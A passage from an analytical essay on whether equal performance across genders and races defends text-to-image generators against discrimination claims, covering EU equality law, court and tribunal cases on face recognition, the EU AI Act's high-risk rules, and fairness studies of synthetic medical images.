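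The word "indirect" has different meanings in computer science and law. In computer science, an indirect representational harm reaches people through others who see the images. Smith and colleagues cite user studies in which pictures changed people's beliefs about how common a group is, and such beliefs may then affect how people treat members of the group. In law, "indirect" means that a practice is neutral in form. The director's statement in *Feryn* caused harm indirectly, by discouraging applicants, but it was direct discrimination because it openly singled out a group. A magazine that shows only male surgeons may cause an indirect representational harm without breaking any discrimination law.

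Harassment is a separate charge, and equal performance is no defence to it. The directives define harassment as unwanted conduct related to a person's sex that violates their dignity and creates a hostile, degrading or offensive environment. This definition does not require a comparison with the other sex, so a service that sent degrading pictures to a woman could not defend itself by showing that it also sent them to men or that the pictures were of high quality.

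### Differences that fidelity and quality miss

The second premise assumes that fidelity and quality fully describe the service. Chakraborty and colleagues challenge this with pairs of images generated from the same random noise. The generators drew the requested gender each time, but the man was doing the job while the woman posed for the camera. Fair Diffusion, an existing debiasing method, still left the woman posing or idle in every pair shown, even when given information about the problem.

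Suppose a model produces a surgeon smiling at the camera for "a female surgeon" and a surgeon at work for "a male surgeon". Both pictures match their prompts, and if they are equally sharp, both would get full marks for fidelity and quality. Yet a woman who wants a picture for her clinic's website gets something less useful than a man does. A developer could reply that users can ask for "a female surgeon operating on a patient", and that a posed picture would then fail on fidelity. That reply works if the model follows the longer prompt equally well for both genders, which the developer would have to test. Women would still have to do extra work whenever men get an active picture from the short prompt.

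Zollo, Rajaneesh and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Effective Discrimination Testing for Generative AI*, found a similar weakness in an experiment on hiring. They had GPT-4o write 250 résumés for a job as a social worker and made four versions of each, differing only in the name and email address, which suggested a white, Black, Asian or Hispanic applicant. They then had five small language models summarise the résumés and scored the summaries with ROUGE, which measures how much of a reference summary's wording each one contains. For every model, the average scores of the four groups were within 0.02 of one another, so each model seemed to perform equally well for all four.

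Another language model played the role of a hiring manager and decided whom to interview. When it used summaries from Llama-2-7B, which had the best ROUGE scores, it selected white applicants at a rate about 5% higher than Black or Hispanic applicants. With summaries from Gemma-2-2B, the largest gap between groups was below 2%. To find the source of the bias, Zollo and colleagues had Llama-2-7B summarise the résumés without names, then added the names afterwards. The decisions became much less biased, which suggests that the summaries had caused most of the gap.

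A score can even favor the candidate who fares worse. A model called Qwen-2 summarized the same résumé under two names, and the summary for "Diego Hernandez" scored 0.42 while the one for "John Harris" scored 0.33. But Harris's summary was longer and more positive and contained a term that suggested emotional intelligence, and only Harris got an interview.

This was a simulation about race and text, with a language model in place of a manager, so the size of the gap is weak evidence about real hiring. The gap might not count as substantial under the four-fifths rule. If it was 5 percentage points, the lower interview rate would fall below 80% of the higher one only if fewer than 25% of white applicants got interviews. Still, the experiment shows that equal scores on a general measure don't guarantee equal outcomes when someone acts on the output.

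A defender of the second premise can reply that ROUGE was the wrong measure. Zollo and colleagues agree that better measures would help. They compared the length and tone of the summaries and how often words about reliability and emotional intelligence appeared, and Gemma-2-2B was fairer than Llama-2-7B on all of these. The equivalent for images would be to check whether the person is working, what they are wearing and whether they look competent. Measuring performance this way makes the premise more plausible, but CLIPScore and FID are then no longer enough to establish that performance is equal.

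### Equality that depends on the test

The third premise, that performance is equal, may be true under the tester's conditions but false under the user's, as the other three case studies by Zollo and colleagues illustrate.

The second concerned red teaming, in which testers try to provoke harmful output. Seven language models each wrote 1,000 hostile question templates, such as one asking why people dislike a certain group. Zollo and colleagues filled in the word "women", put the questions to four chatbots and measured how often the answers were toxic. Across all the questions, Llama3-8B was the easiest to provoke. But on the questions written by Mistral-7B alone, Llama3-8B appeared the least biased of the four.

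The third study placed hostile questions about homosexual people after zero, one, three or five ordinary exchanges about mathematics or health. Gemma-2-9B looked less discriminatory than the smaller Gemma-2-2B when the question came alone, but more discriminatory within a conversation. People often generate images over several turns too, asking for a first version and then for changes, so a test of single prompts may not represent what they experience.

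In the fourth study, Zollo and colleagues tested Stable Diffusion 3 on prompts for white, Asian, Latina and Black women. They varied the guidance scale, which controls how strongly the prompt steers the picture, from 3 to 13, and used a classifier to score how sexual each image was. At 3, the scores were similar for all groups. From 7 upwards, the scores for Latina women were much higher, while those for the other groups remained low. A developer who tested only at 3 could truthfully report nearly equal scores, but users who raised the setting to 7 or more would get more sexualized images of Latina women than of the other groups. The study compared groups of women, but the same problem could arise between women and men.

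A developer can reply that no test covers every setting, and that it should be responsible only for the settings it recommends. This reply is reasonable when a user has chosen an unusual setting. It is less convincing for settings that the product offers as ordinary choices, or that another company chooses when it builds the model into its own product.

The form of the prompt matters even more. Suppose a careers website generates a portrait of each member from their job title alone, and the model always draws a man when the prompt is "a surgeon". Every female surgeon then gets a picture of a man, even though the model may draw "a female surgeon" perfectly, because the website never uses that prompt. For members, the relevant measure of performance is how often the portrait matches their gender, which is 100% for male surgeons and 0% for female ones. A performance test would reveal this problem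 if it used the website's real prompts, but not if it used prompt pairs.

### Equal averages and unequal treatment

Even if the first three premises were true, the conclusion would need care, because the people who bring the claim can get unequal results when the averages for women and men are equal. Suppose a company builds an image service for garages on a model whose failures on female mechanics are offset by its failures on male nurses, leaving its averages equal. The garages mostly need images of mechanics, so the service will draw women worse than men.

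The US Supreme Court rejected a defence based on equal overall results in *Connecticut v. Teal* (1982). The state required candidates for promotion to pass a written examination first, and about 54% of Black candidates passed, compared with about 80% of white candidates. It then promoted about 23% of all the Black candidates and 13.5% of all the white candidates, so the final result favoured Black candidates as a group. The Court held, by five votes to four, that this result did not excuse the examination, because the law protected each person's opportunity to compete and promoting other Black candidates did not help those the examination had excluded.

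By analogy, good pictures of female nurses would not compensate a woman who needs pictures of female mechanics. The analogy is limited because the examination blocked people's careers, whereas a user who gets a wrong picture can often generate another. A developer could argue that a court should judge a general-purpose model by its general results. That argument is stronger for the model's developer than for the garage service, which chose a narrow use and could have tested the model for it.

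*Teal* applied the doctrine of disparate impact, the American counterpart of indirect discrimination. Zollo and colleagues explain that it covers neutral practices that create unjustified disparities in areas such as employment, credit and housing. An employer can defend a practice by showing that it serves a business purpose, but must stop using it if a less discriminatory alternative would serve the same purpose. The doctrine fits a model that chooses whom to interview, because the output leads directly to a decision about a person, but it fits a picture of a surgeon much less well, because the picture does not allocate any opportunity or resource.

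Federal policy has also turned against the doctrine. Zollo and colleagues relied partly on a 2023 executive order on AI, which President Trump revoked in January 2025. In April 2025 he ordered federal agencies to give low priority to enforcing disparate-impact rules. But an executive order cannot repeal a statute, and the ban on disparate impact in employment has been part of the Civil Rights Act since 1991. So workers could still bring their own claims.

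### Performance evidence in two disputes over face recognition

A face recognition case better shows how performance evidence is used in practice. During the pandemic, Robin Pocornie, a master's student at VU Amsterdam, had trouble getting into online exams because the supervision software, Proctorio, did not recognise her face. She suspected her dark skin was the cause. In an answer published by the Tweede Kamer, the lower house of the Dutch parliament, the responsible minister reported that the university could not establish that the software discriminated. The university had based this conclusion on a confidential study by the software's maker.

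In December 2022 the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights issued an interim ruling in Pocornie's favour. According to Erasmus Magazine, it relied on research showing that face recognition generally works worse on darker skin. Privacy International's *Free University must prove anti-cheating software did not discriminate* reports that the university had ten weeks to prove that the software had not discriminated. General evidence about face recognition, together with Pocornie's own experience, was enough to shift the burden of proof to the university. If a court took the same approach to image generators, studies of other models might help a claimant shift the burden.

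The university won on the main point in October 2023, when the Institute found that the software, Proctorio, had not discriminated against Pocornie. Times Higher Education's *University’s use of online proctor in exams ‘not discriminatory’* (2023) reports that the university had argued that the login problems affected everyone. This is an equal-performance defence, since it denies a particular disadvantage without claiming that the software worked well. VU Amsterdam's *Ruling Netherlands Institute for Human Rights* (2023) describes the ruling as a finding about an individual case. It does not establish that Proctorio worked equally well for all students.

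Ad Valvas' *‘VU didn’t discriminate with software, but they did with handling the complaint’* reports that the Institute did, however, find discrimination in how the university handled Pocornie's complaint. Equal performance could not answer that finding, because it concerned the university's own conduct.

Pocornie's complaint was also against the university, not the company that made the software. This matches Hacker and colleagues' account of EU law, under which the organisation that uses an AI system is usually liable for discrimination, whether or not it was at fault. They argue that developers should share the liability, since developers choose the training data and settings. For now, a hospital or website that buys an image generator may need performance evidence that only the developer has.

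The Court of Appeal of England and Wales dealt with that difficulty in *R (Bridges) v South Wales Police* (2020). Edward Bridges had challenged the force's use of live face recognition in public places. The court held that the force had breached the duty of British public authorities to consider how their actions affect equality. The force had never properly checked whether the software was biased by race or sex, and the manufacturer would not disclose its training data, citing commercial confidentiality.

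The force had some figures on false alerts for men and women. But it didn't know how many of each the cameras had scanned, because the system quickly deleted the data of people who did not match its watchlist. Without those totals, nobody could calculate error rates. If the cameras scanned twice as many men as women, for example, equal numbers of false alerts would mean the software was twice as likely to misidentify a woman.

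The court found that the force had failed to investigate whether the software was biased, not that it was biased. That failure is a separate issue from indirect discrimination. This duty would give a public hospital a reason to test an image generator before using it, even if no one had complained. A good result would help show that the hospital had taken the duty seriously, but the hospital would also have to consider other effects on equality, such as who appears when a prompt names no gender.

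### Measures that preserve existing inequality

Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell object to equal-error measures more generally in *Bias preservation in machine learning* (2020). They call a fairness measure bias-preserving if a system automatically satisfies it by reproducing its target data without error. Equalized odds is bias-preserving, since a system that makes no errors has equal error rates. Bias-transforming measures, such as demographic parity, can require the system to depart from its target data.

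Suppose an employer considered 100 men and 100 equally qualified women, and hired 60 of the men and 30 of the women. A program that copies these decisions perfectly has an error rate of zero for both groups, so it satisfies equalized odds while selecting men at twice the rate of women. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell argue that EU law aims at substantive equality, which means improving the position of disadvantaged groups as well as treating everyone consistently. They say anyone who uses a bias-preserving measure such as equalized odds where society is already unequal should have to justify that choice.

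Performance parity has the same property, except that prompts take the place of past decisions. Suppose a model receives 1,000 requests for surgeons, of which 600 name no gender, 300 ask for men and 100 ask for women. If it follows every gendered prompt perfectly and draws only men for the neutral ones, it will produce 900 men and 100 women. The model satisfies performance parity, and any imbalance in what users ask for carries over into the images.

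There are three good replies. The first is that a prompt is a request, while a hiring record may be the result of discrimination. A model that draws a man for someone who asked for a man doesn't repeat an injustice against anyone, and one that overrides such requests fails its users, as Google's Gemini did when asked for German soldiers. This reply is convincing for gender-explicit prompts, but it doesn't cover the 600 neutral prompts, which left the gender to the model.

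The second reply is that performance parity doesn't have to be the only test. A model can draw women and men equally well on request and also draw both for gender-neutral prompts, so a developer can test for each of these. Anyone who gives this reply accepts that equal performance alone is not enough, and so concedes the main point to Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell.

The third reply comes from the text of the law. Both directives allow, but do not require, member states to adopt measures that compensate for disadvantages or promote full equality in practice. This permission would be largely unnecessary if the ban on indirect discrimination already required every neutral practice to correct existing inequality. But a neutral practice can still be unlawful because its effect is to turn an existing inequality into a new disadvantage. The text therefore supports the view that not every system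 has to reduce existing inequality, but one that passes it on may need a justification.

### Equal performance and the search for a justification

If a claimant establishes a disadvantage, evidence of equal performance can help their case. Suppose the female surgeons on the careers website persuade a court that the male portraits put them at a disadvantage with employers. The website then has to show that its practice is an appropriate and necessary means to a legitimate aim.

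The website might argue that most surgeons are men and that the model only reflects this. Hacker and colleagues reject such an argument in the context of direct discrimination, because the law is meant to prevent people from defending a historical bias by pointing to the status quo. They would expect a developer to at least make reasonable efforts to diversify the training data or the output.

The better the evidence of equal performance, the harder it would also be for the website to argue that it needs all-male portraits to provide good portraits cheaply. If the developer has shown that the model draws female surgeons as well as male ones, the website could ask members which gender they want and add one word to the prompt without losing quality. Evidence that this change damages the images would help the website more. Teo and colleagues found such damage with one method of balancing groups,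 but they also found that ordinary words avoided it if those words described the feature well, and "female" is an ordinary word.

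## Which uses of image generators are high-risk, and what must be measured

Unlike the equality directives, the EU's Artificial Intelligence Act requires companies to look for bias before anyone complains. Nearly all of its rules on bias apply only to high-risk systems, and few image generators are high-risk. Even for those that are, the Act sets no limit on the gap between women and men.

### Classification by intended purpose

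The AI Act classifies a system as high-risk based on its intended purpose, not its technology. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up copy of the current text, defines this purpose as the use that the provider describes in its instructions, advertising and technical documents. The provider is normally the company that develops the system and markets it under its own name.

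Some AI systems are high-risk because they are regulated products, or safety components of such products, that an outside body must assess before they go on sale. *High-risk AI systems*, a guide by the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur, gives toys and medical devices as examples. Software that only adds convenience or efficiency to such a product is not a safety component unless its failure would endanger health or safety.

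Other systems are high-risk because their purpose is listed in Annex III of the EU AI Act. The annex covers eight areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services, law enforcement, migration, and justice and democratic processes. Only certain uses within each area count. The education entry, for example, covers admissions, assessment and the monitoring of students during tests, so it doesn't cover a generator that illustrates a lecturer's slides. A system with a listed use is still exempt if it poses no significant risk, for instance because it performs only a narrow procedural task. Systems that profile people never qualify for this exemption.

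Most image generation, from magazine illustrations to product advertising, therefore falls outside the high-risk class. *It's complicated* (Meding, 2025) cites an official estimate that 5% to 15% of all AI systems are high-risk. The estimate dates from 2021, before today's image generators. The share of image generators that are high-risk is probably lower, because the annex mainly concerns systems that assess or identify people.

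General-purpose generators are harder to classify. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) treat a provider as intending high-risk uses if it presents its system as suitable for almost anything and does not consistently exclude those uses. This applies particularly where the uses are feasible and reasonably foreseeable. Excluding them in the terms of service is not enough if the advertising promotes them. Read literally, the rule could cover a generator advertised as able to make any image a user can imagine, but only if generating an image can itself be a high-risk use. The most likely candidates are job advertisements, police sketches and training data for biometric systems.

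The guidelines are not binding, and only the Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. The Commission published the draft on 19 May 2026 and took comments until 23 June, according to Jones Day's *Draft EU Guidelines Clarify When AI Systems Are High-Risk* (2026). The firm expected a final version before the high-risk duties apply.

### Pictures for a job advertisement

Annex III covers systems for recruiting or selecting people, including those that place targeted job advertisements. The European Commission reasons that targeting determines who learns of a vacancy. The Commission doesn't mention systems that make the pictures in those advertisements, but it treats the annex's examples as an open list and counts attracting applicants as part of recruitment.

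The draft's closest example is a tool that writes job descriptions. If a recruiter specifies the tasks and qualifications and the tool only puts them into words, it performs a narrow procedural task and is exempt. If the tool chooses the qualifications, it is high-risk. By analogy, a tool that draws "a female surgeon" at a recruiter's request is probably exempt. A tool that is given only the job title has more influence, because it determines who appears in the advertisement. But a picture, unlike a list of qualifications, doesn't exclude anyone from applying, so this tool may well be exempt too.

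A product that both generates the image for a job advertisement and selects who sees it would probably be high-risk, because the Commission assesses connected systems as a whole when their joint output influences decisions about individuals. Making a recruitment leaflet that promotes a hospital as an employer, without advertising a particular vacancy, is not a high-risk use. The leaflet could still raise an equality-law question under the employment directive, even though the Act's duties on bias do not apply.

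As with the careers website, a test of such a tool should include the neutral prompts that recruiters actually enter, not only prompt pairs.

### A suspect's likeness from a witness description

Wan and colleagues worried about image generators being used to draw police sketches, but it is unclear whether that use is high-risk. Annex III lists five law-enforcement uses, and two come close to covering it: evaluating the reliability of evidence and profiling people during a criminal investigation.

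A sketch generator doesn't judge whether evidence is reliable, so it doesn't belong in the category for systems that do. The European Commission's draft excludes forensic reconstruction and image enhancement from that category for the same reason. Profiling is a better fit, because the draft's examples of high-risk profiling include systems that use witness descriptions and other personal data to infer a person's traits and single out potential suspects.

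A sketch generator doesn't pick anyone out of a register, which is an argument against calling it profiling. But it does infer traits, because a witness may remember only a woman of about thirty with short hair, and the model then has to supply the nose, jaw and skin tone. If a court regarded this as profiling, the provider could not use the exemption for minor tasks.

The case for strict duties is stronger if the police run the sketch through face recognition. Searching a database for a person's face without that person's active involvement is remote biometric identification, which is high-risk. If one product both drew the face and ran the search, the whole product would probably be high-risk, although a provider could object that a generated face is nobody's biometric data. If the police used two separate products, the duties might not apply to the generator, even though its picture determined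 whom the search found.

The Act defines performance as a system's ability to achieve its intended purpose, which here is to produce a recognisable likeness. CLIPScore cannot measure that, because a picture can match every word of the description and still resemble someone else. In a better test, volunteers would describe people from memory, the system would produce sketches from the descriptions, and others would try to identify the people sketched. The tester would report how often they succeeded, separately for sketches of women and men.

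### Synthetic faces for training a biometric system

A company may use an image generator to make faces for training a face recognition system. That system is high-risk if it performs remote identification, but it falls outside the biometric class if it only confirms that people are who they claim to be, as when someone unlocks a phone. The European Commission also places authentication for online exams outside that class, although Annex III separately covers software that monitors students for prohibited behaviour during tests.

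The generator is probably not high-risk, since its purpose is to make pictures, not to identify anyone. But when its pictures are used to train a high-risk recognition system, Article 10 of the Act requires that system's provider to examine the training data for bias. The data must also be "sufficiently representative" and have suitable statistical properties for the people on whom the system will be used.

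Of the three cases, this one depends most directly on equal performance across genders. The company can get equal numbers of women and men by asking for them, but the generator might still draw women less accurately or, as DALL-E 2 did with announcers, with less variety. A recognition system trained on such faces might learn to tell men apart better than it tells women apart. FID is useful here because it is sensitive to a lack of variety, but the decisive test is the recognition system's error rate on photographs of real women and men.

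### What the Act requires about groups

Five parts of the Act bear on differences between groups. All five apply only to high-risk systems.

| Provision | Duty of the provider | Does it go beyond disclosure? |
|---|---|---|
| Article 9 | Reduce risks to fundamental rights to an acceptable level, and test against metrics and thresholds fixed in advance | Yes, but the provider chooses the metrics and thresholds |
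| Article 10 | Examine training, validation and testing data for bias, and take appropriate measures against it | Yes, for the data |
| Article 13 | State performance for specific groups in the instructions for use, "when appropriate" | No |
| Article 15 | Achieve an appropriate level of accuracy and declare it | Yes, but not for each group |
| Annex IV | Document the metrics used to measure potentially discriminatory impacts | No |

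None of these provisions requires equal performance. Article 9 comes closest to the tolerance band that Smith and colleagues recommend, because the provider must set its thresholds before testing. But Deman (2026) points out in a student thesis, *Algorithmic Bias and Discrimination in High-Risk AI Systems*, that the Act doesn't explain what the metrics or thresholds should be. A provider could set a threshold for overall accuracy and none for the gap between genders.

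Suppose a sketch generator produces a recognisable likeness for 70% of men and 50% of women, and 80% of the suspects in the test are men. Its overall accuracy is 0.8 × 70% + 0.2 × 50%, or 66%. If the provider had set a threshold of 60%, the system would pass despite a gap of 20 percentage points between men and women. Article 15 would require the provider to declare the system's accuracy, but Article 13 would require it to publish separate rates for men and women only if that was "appropriate". A gap this large would almost certainly be worth reporting to the police. Article 9 might also require the provider to reduce the gap, because a worse likeness could expose more innocent women to suspicion.

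Article 13 fits image generators badly because it concerns the groups "on which the system is intended to be used". For a face recognition system, these are the people it scans, and for a sketch generator, they are presumably the suspects. But a recruiter who generates a picture of a surgeon for a job advertisement isn't using the system on anyone, since the surgeon doesn't exist. A provider could therefore argue that the article doesn't require separate performance figures for pictures of women and men, even though the advertisement might affect real applicants.

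Meding reads Article 10 as a rule about the data that go into a system, not the results that come out. But a generator can exaggerate an imbalance in its training images, so the provider could examine and even correct those images without finding out how large the exaggeration is. A company that builds a recruitment tool on someone else's model may not be able to see the training images at all.

The Act regulates biased outputs in one situation, when a system continues to learn after its release. Article 15 requires the provider of such a system to reduce the risk that biased outputs will influence its later inputs. The rule doesn't cover a generator that stays fixed after its release, even if its pictures are biased.

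### Sensitive data for detecting bias

A company may need data about people's ethnicity to find out whether a system works less well for one ethnic group. EU data protection law treats this as a special category of data and normally restricts its use. The original AI Act made an exception for providers of high-risk systems that needed such data to detect and correct bias. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), an amending regulation, moved the exception to a new Article 4a and extended it to organisations that use high-risk systems, and to providers and users of other AI systems and models.

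A company may still process the data only if other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not work. It must limit access to the data and delete them when it has corrected the bias or the retention period ends, whichever comes first. Deman objects that checking for bias never really ends, so it is hard to say when the company has finished. For systems that are not high-risk, the new article permits bias detection but doesn't require it. The European Disability Forum (EDF, 2026) criticised the proposal for making sensitive data easier to use instead of placing stronger duties on developers.

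Lawyers also disagree about how much the exception permits. Deman argues that a company relying on the original version needs a separate legal basis in data protection law. The preamble to the Omnibus, however, describes both the original exception and the new article as a legal basis. This is good evidence of what the legislators intended, though a preamble is not binding in itself.

The change matters less for gender than for race, because gender is not a special category of data. Testers also don't need real people's data to generate pictures of imaginary women and men. The exception is useful when testers want to compare real users by ethnicity, or to check whether a detector misclassifies darker-skinned women more often, as the systems in *Gender Shades* did.

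### Dates and standards

The Omnibus postponed the duties for high-risk systems. It entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to *Rewriting the rules of AI*, an article from IAPP, an association of privacy professionals.

| Type of high-risk system | Original date | New date |
|---|---|---|
| Uses in Annex III, such as recruitment and law enforcement | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| Regulated products, such as medical devices | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

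No provider has to meet the Act's high-risk requirements yet. According to the European Commission, systems already on the market will have to meet them only if their design later changes significantly, but systems for public authorities must comply by August 2030 even if unchanged. A police force could therefore keep using an older sketch generator that doesn't meet the requirements for some time.

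The delay was partly because the technical standards were late. The Commission has asked CEN and CENELEC, two European standards bodies, to work out the details of the Act's requirements, including a standard on bias. Providers could use such standards to show that they comply. For image generators, the most useful additions would be a list of acceptable metrics, a minimum number of images and a rule for setting the tolerance band.

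A standard may not be able to add all of this. Meding argues that standards bodies must stay within the law, so they may be unable to require bias tests for outputs if the Act requires them only for input data. Article 9 gives standards bodies a better starting point than Article 10, because it already requires tests of the whole system. Meding also warns that a standard can create a false sense of safety, since a provider might follow every step of an approved procedure and still sell a system that discriminates.

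### Bias rules and equality law

Scholars have asked whether the Act's bias rules replace ordinary discrimination law or add to it. Meding suggests that the Act, as the more specific law, could take precedence on the matters it regulates, while the equality directives still govern the rest. Since Meding thinks the Act mostly regulates inputs, people could still use the directives to challenge discriminatory outputs.

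Deman cites Meding and reaches much the same conclusion by a different argument. Deman argues that the Act is a product-safety law that treats bias as a technical defect, whereas discrimination is a legal judgement about how people have been treated. A system could therefore meet every requirement of the Act and still discriminate unlawfully. The two differ mainly in emphasis. Meding finds it unclear why the Act treats inputs and outputs so differently and hopes that standards and court rulings will clarify the relationship, while Deman sees the limitation as a consequence of using product-safety law.

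On either view, a provider cannot answer a discrimination claim just by showing that it complied with the Act. The records the Act requires would still support the provider's defence if they documented tests showing a small gap, and would help the claimant if they showed that the provider had measured a large gap and ignored it. But the technical documentation goes to the authorities, not the public, so a claimant might have trouble getting it.

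Deman also identifies a gap in the Act, which sets duties for individual systems even though bias can emerge when several interact. For example, a sketch generator might draw women with rather similar faces, and a face recognition system might be worse at telling similar faces apart. Even if neither fault were serious by itself, together they could lead the police to the wrong woman. The Commission's plan to assess connected systems as a whole would help if one company supplied both systems, but not if the police combined the systems themselves.

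The rules on discrimination mostly do not apply to general-purpose models. Meding found that the Act covers discrimination by such models only implicitly, through its definitions of "systemic risk" and "serious incident". The first applies only to the most advanced models. Other rules apply to image generators, such as transparency duties for deepfakes and the ban on intimate images of real people without their consent, but they do not require anyone to compare performance across genders.

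The company best able to measure a performance gap between genders often has no duty under the Act to do so. The developer of a general image model has the training data and can test the model thoroughly, but its duties are light unless the model's intended purpose makes it part of a high-risk system. A company that turns the model into a high-risk product takes on the provider's duties, but may have to carry them out without access to the training data or the model's inner workings. It can still generate images from prompt pairs, compare the results, and use the figures in its instructions and technical documentation.

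## Equal quality in synthetic medical images

Medical researchers generate images mainly because they have too few real ones. Some diseases are rare, patient privacy limits the sharing of scans, and some groups of patients barely appear in existing collections. In *CompDiff enables fair and zero shot medical image generation across demographic intersections*, Ibrahim, Elen and colleagues (2026) trained generators on 62,094 chest X-rays, which included only 47 to 92 images for each of the rarest combinations of age, sex and race. A generator can produce more X-rays of such patients for training diagnostic models.

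O'Malley, of the University of St Andrews, notes that teachers can also use text-to-image models to generate customised illustrations for anatomy and dermatology, but that the textbooks these models are trained on show too few people with darker skin.

Prompts for medical image generators usually combine demographic and clinical details, such as a patient's age, race and sex followed by a radiologist's findings. The patient's sex comes from patient records, so these studies mostly compare recorded sex rather than perceived gender.

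### From a worse image to a worse diagnosis

A diagnostic model learns from images with labels such as "pleural effusion", which is fluid around the lung. If a generator often fails to draw the fluid in X-rays of women, the training set will contain women's X-rays with the wrong label, and the model may learn to miss the disease in real women.

Suppose a developer has 1,000 real X-rays of men with an effusion but only 100 of women, and generates 900 more of women to even out the numbers. If 20% of the generated X-rays show no fluid, 180 of the 1,000 women's images have the wrong label, while the men's labels are all correct. Ibrahim and colleagues use the term "imbalanced generator problem" for this situation, in which a model can learn a distorted picture of a group from images meant to help that group.

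Equal performance can mean three things for synthetic medical images. The images of women and men might be equally close to real scans, as measured by FID. They might show the requested disease and anatomy equally often. Or a diagnostic model trained on them might be equally accurate for women and men.

### Equal FID

*FairDiffusion* (Luo, Khan and colleagues, 2024) is the first comprehensive study of fairness in medical text-to-image models. The researchers found that Stable Diffusion's performance differed significantly by gender, race and ethnicity. They also assembled FairGenMed, a dataset of 10,000 images of the back of the eye, where doctors look for signs of glaucoma. Their method, also called FairDiffusion, adjusts how much each group's errors count during training.

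Ibrahim and colleagues compared FairDiffusion with RoentGen-v2, which puts the patient's age, race and sex in the text prompt, and with their own method, CompDiff. CompDiff encodes each attribute separately, so that the model can combine what it has learned about Asian patients, women and people over 80 even if its training data included no Asian women over 80. On the eye images, the FID (lower is better) was 72.7 for RoentGen-v2, 64.2 for FairDiffusion and 60.1 for CompDiff. On chest X-rays, it was 88.4, 85.6 and 74.7, respectively.

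To take account of groups, they also used an equity-scaled FID, which simplifies to

ES-FID = FID + (1/k) × Σⱼ |FID − FID(j)|,

where k is the number of groups and FID(j) is the score for group j. The second term measures how far the groups' scores lie from the overall score. For chest X-rays grouped by age, sex and race together, CompDiff had the best ES-FID, 12.1, against 14.2 for RoentGen-v2 and 14.3 for FairDiffusion. But subtracting each method's overall FID, computed from the same features, leaves a second term of about 5.5 for all three. CompDiff's images were better on average, but on this measure they were no more equal.

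In a harder test, Ibrahim and colleagues checked whether the methods could generate images of patients from groups missing from the training data. They removed 16 combinations of age, sex and race, eight at a time, and trained each method three times on each reduced set. They computed FID with features learned from RadImageNet, a collection of radiological images, and with the usual Inception features. CompDiff had the best average score for all 16 combinations with RadImageNet features and for 12 with Inception features.

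Half of these combinations describe women and half describe men of the same ages and races, which allows eight direct comparisons between the sexes. The result for CompDiff depends on the features.

| Features | Average FID, women | Average FID, men | Comparisons in which women scored better |
|---|---|---|---|
| RadImageNet | 7.6 | 9.5 | 8 of 8 |
| Inception | 159.6 | 139.8 | 1 of 8 |

The other two methods show the same reversal. Across all three, images of women scored better in 23 of 24 comparisons with RadImageNet features, but images of men scored better in 23 of 24 when the same images were compared with Inception features. Differences in group size may contribute, since small groups inflate FID. Ibrahim and colleagues warn that their results can be used to rank methods within a group, but not to rank groups against each other.

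FID can even improve when a generator ignores the patient's sex. In one experiment by Ibrahim and colleagues, a version with demographic details in the prompt had an FID of 94.5, and a classifier recognised the requested sex in 99% of its X-rays. Without those details, the FID improved to 70.9, but the classifier's agreement with the requested sex fell to 52%, about what guessing would give. For their main chest X-ray comparison, they therefore considered only versions of CompDiff that scored at least 98% on this check.

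In *FairGen*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) balanced the combinations of group and disease in the training data, added a term that rewards variety, and trained the generator on doctors' choices between pairs of images. They compared the generator with Stable Diffusion on three kinds of image, but tested for differences by sex only on chest X-rays.

| Images | Groups | Change in overall FID | Variance of FID between groups |
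|---|---|---|---|
| Skin | Light, medium and dark skin | −10.1% | From 862.2 to 317.3 |
| Chest X-rays | Women and men | −13.0% | From 11.8 to 4.0 |
| Brain MRI | Under 75, and 75 or over | −3.0% | From 16.5 to 2.0 |

The variance fell by 66%, from 11.8 to 4.0, but because variance is a squared quantity, the FID gap between women and men shrank by about 42%. Variance also doesn't show which sex had the better images. These scores come from one set of features, so the X-ray result could change with another set, as it did for CompDiff.

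### Equal clinical correctness

Doctors can judge whether an image shows the right disease, which FID does not measure. Two radiologists examined X-rays from the 16 combinations that Ibrahim and colleagues had withheld from training. The X-rays came in sets of three for the same patient description, normally one from each generator. In 12 of the 96 assessments, a real X-ray replaced one of the three. The radiologists did not know which was which. They rated realism from 1 to 5, and agreement with the requested findings from −2 (complete mismatch) to +2 (perfect match).

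| Source | Realism | Agreement with findings | Chosen as most realistic |
|---|---|---|---|
| RoentGen-v2 | 2.36 | −0.05 | 7% |
| FairDiffusion | 4.13 | +0.01 | 37% |
| CompDiff | 4.17 | +0.47 | 48% |
| Real X-rays | 4.92 | +0.75 | 92% |

FairDiffusion's X-rays looked almost as realistic as CompDiff's and much more realistic than RoentGen-v2's, but they matched the requested findings no better than RoentGen-v2's did. Realism is therefore a poor guide to clinical correctness. Even the real X-rays scored only +0.75 for agreement, partly because some findings describe a change since an earlier scan, which a single image can't show.

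The study is good evidence that CompDiff's images were more correct overall, but it doesn't show that they were equally correct for women and men, because the ratings compare generators rather than sexes. The study was also small, and the two radiologists who rated the images were co-authors of the paper. Only four sets were rated by both of them, too few to show how closely they agreed.

Li and colleagues asked experts whether a generated or an original image better matched the features of a disease. The experts preferred the generated image in 55% of comparisons for chest X-rays, 85% for skin and 25% for brain scans. If both kinds of image showed the disease equally well, the figure should be about 50%. A figure of 85% isn't necessarily good, because the generator may have produced unusually obvious cases, and a diagnostic model also has to recognise less obvious ones.

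### Skin disease from general image generators

General-purpose image generators often depict the wrong skin disease. In *Image Generation of Common Dermatological Diagnoses by Artificial Intelligence*, Kooper-Johnson, Lim and colleagues (2025) showed six dermatology doctors 30 images of ten common conditions. Ten images came from DALL-E 2, ten came from DALL-E 3 and ten were clinical photographs.

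The doctors gave the intended diagnosis for 25% of the DALL-E 2 images, 57% of the DALL-E 3 images and 72% of the photographs. But they recognised every DALL-E 3 image as artificial, compared with 42% of the DALL-E 2 images. The DALL-E 3 images were more cartoonish but showed specific signs, such as the scaly skin of psoriasis.

Accuracy also varied by disease. For DALL-E 3, the doctors were right 11 times out of 12 on pigmentation disorders but only twice out of 12 on infections. A comparison between women and men must therefore use the same diseases for both.

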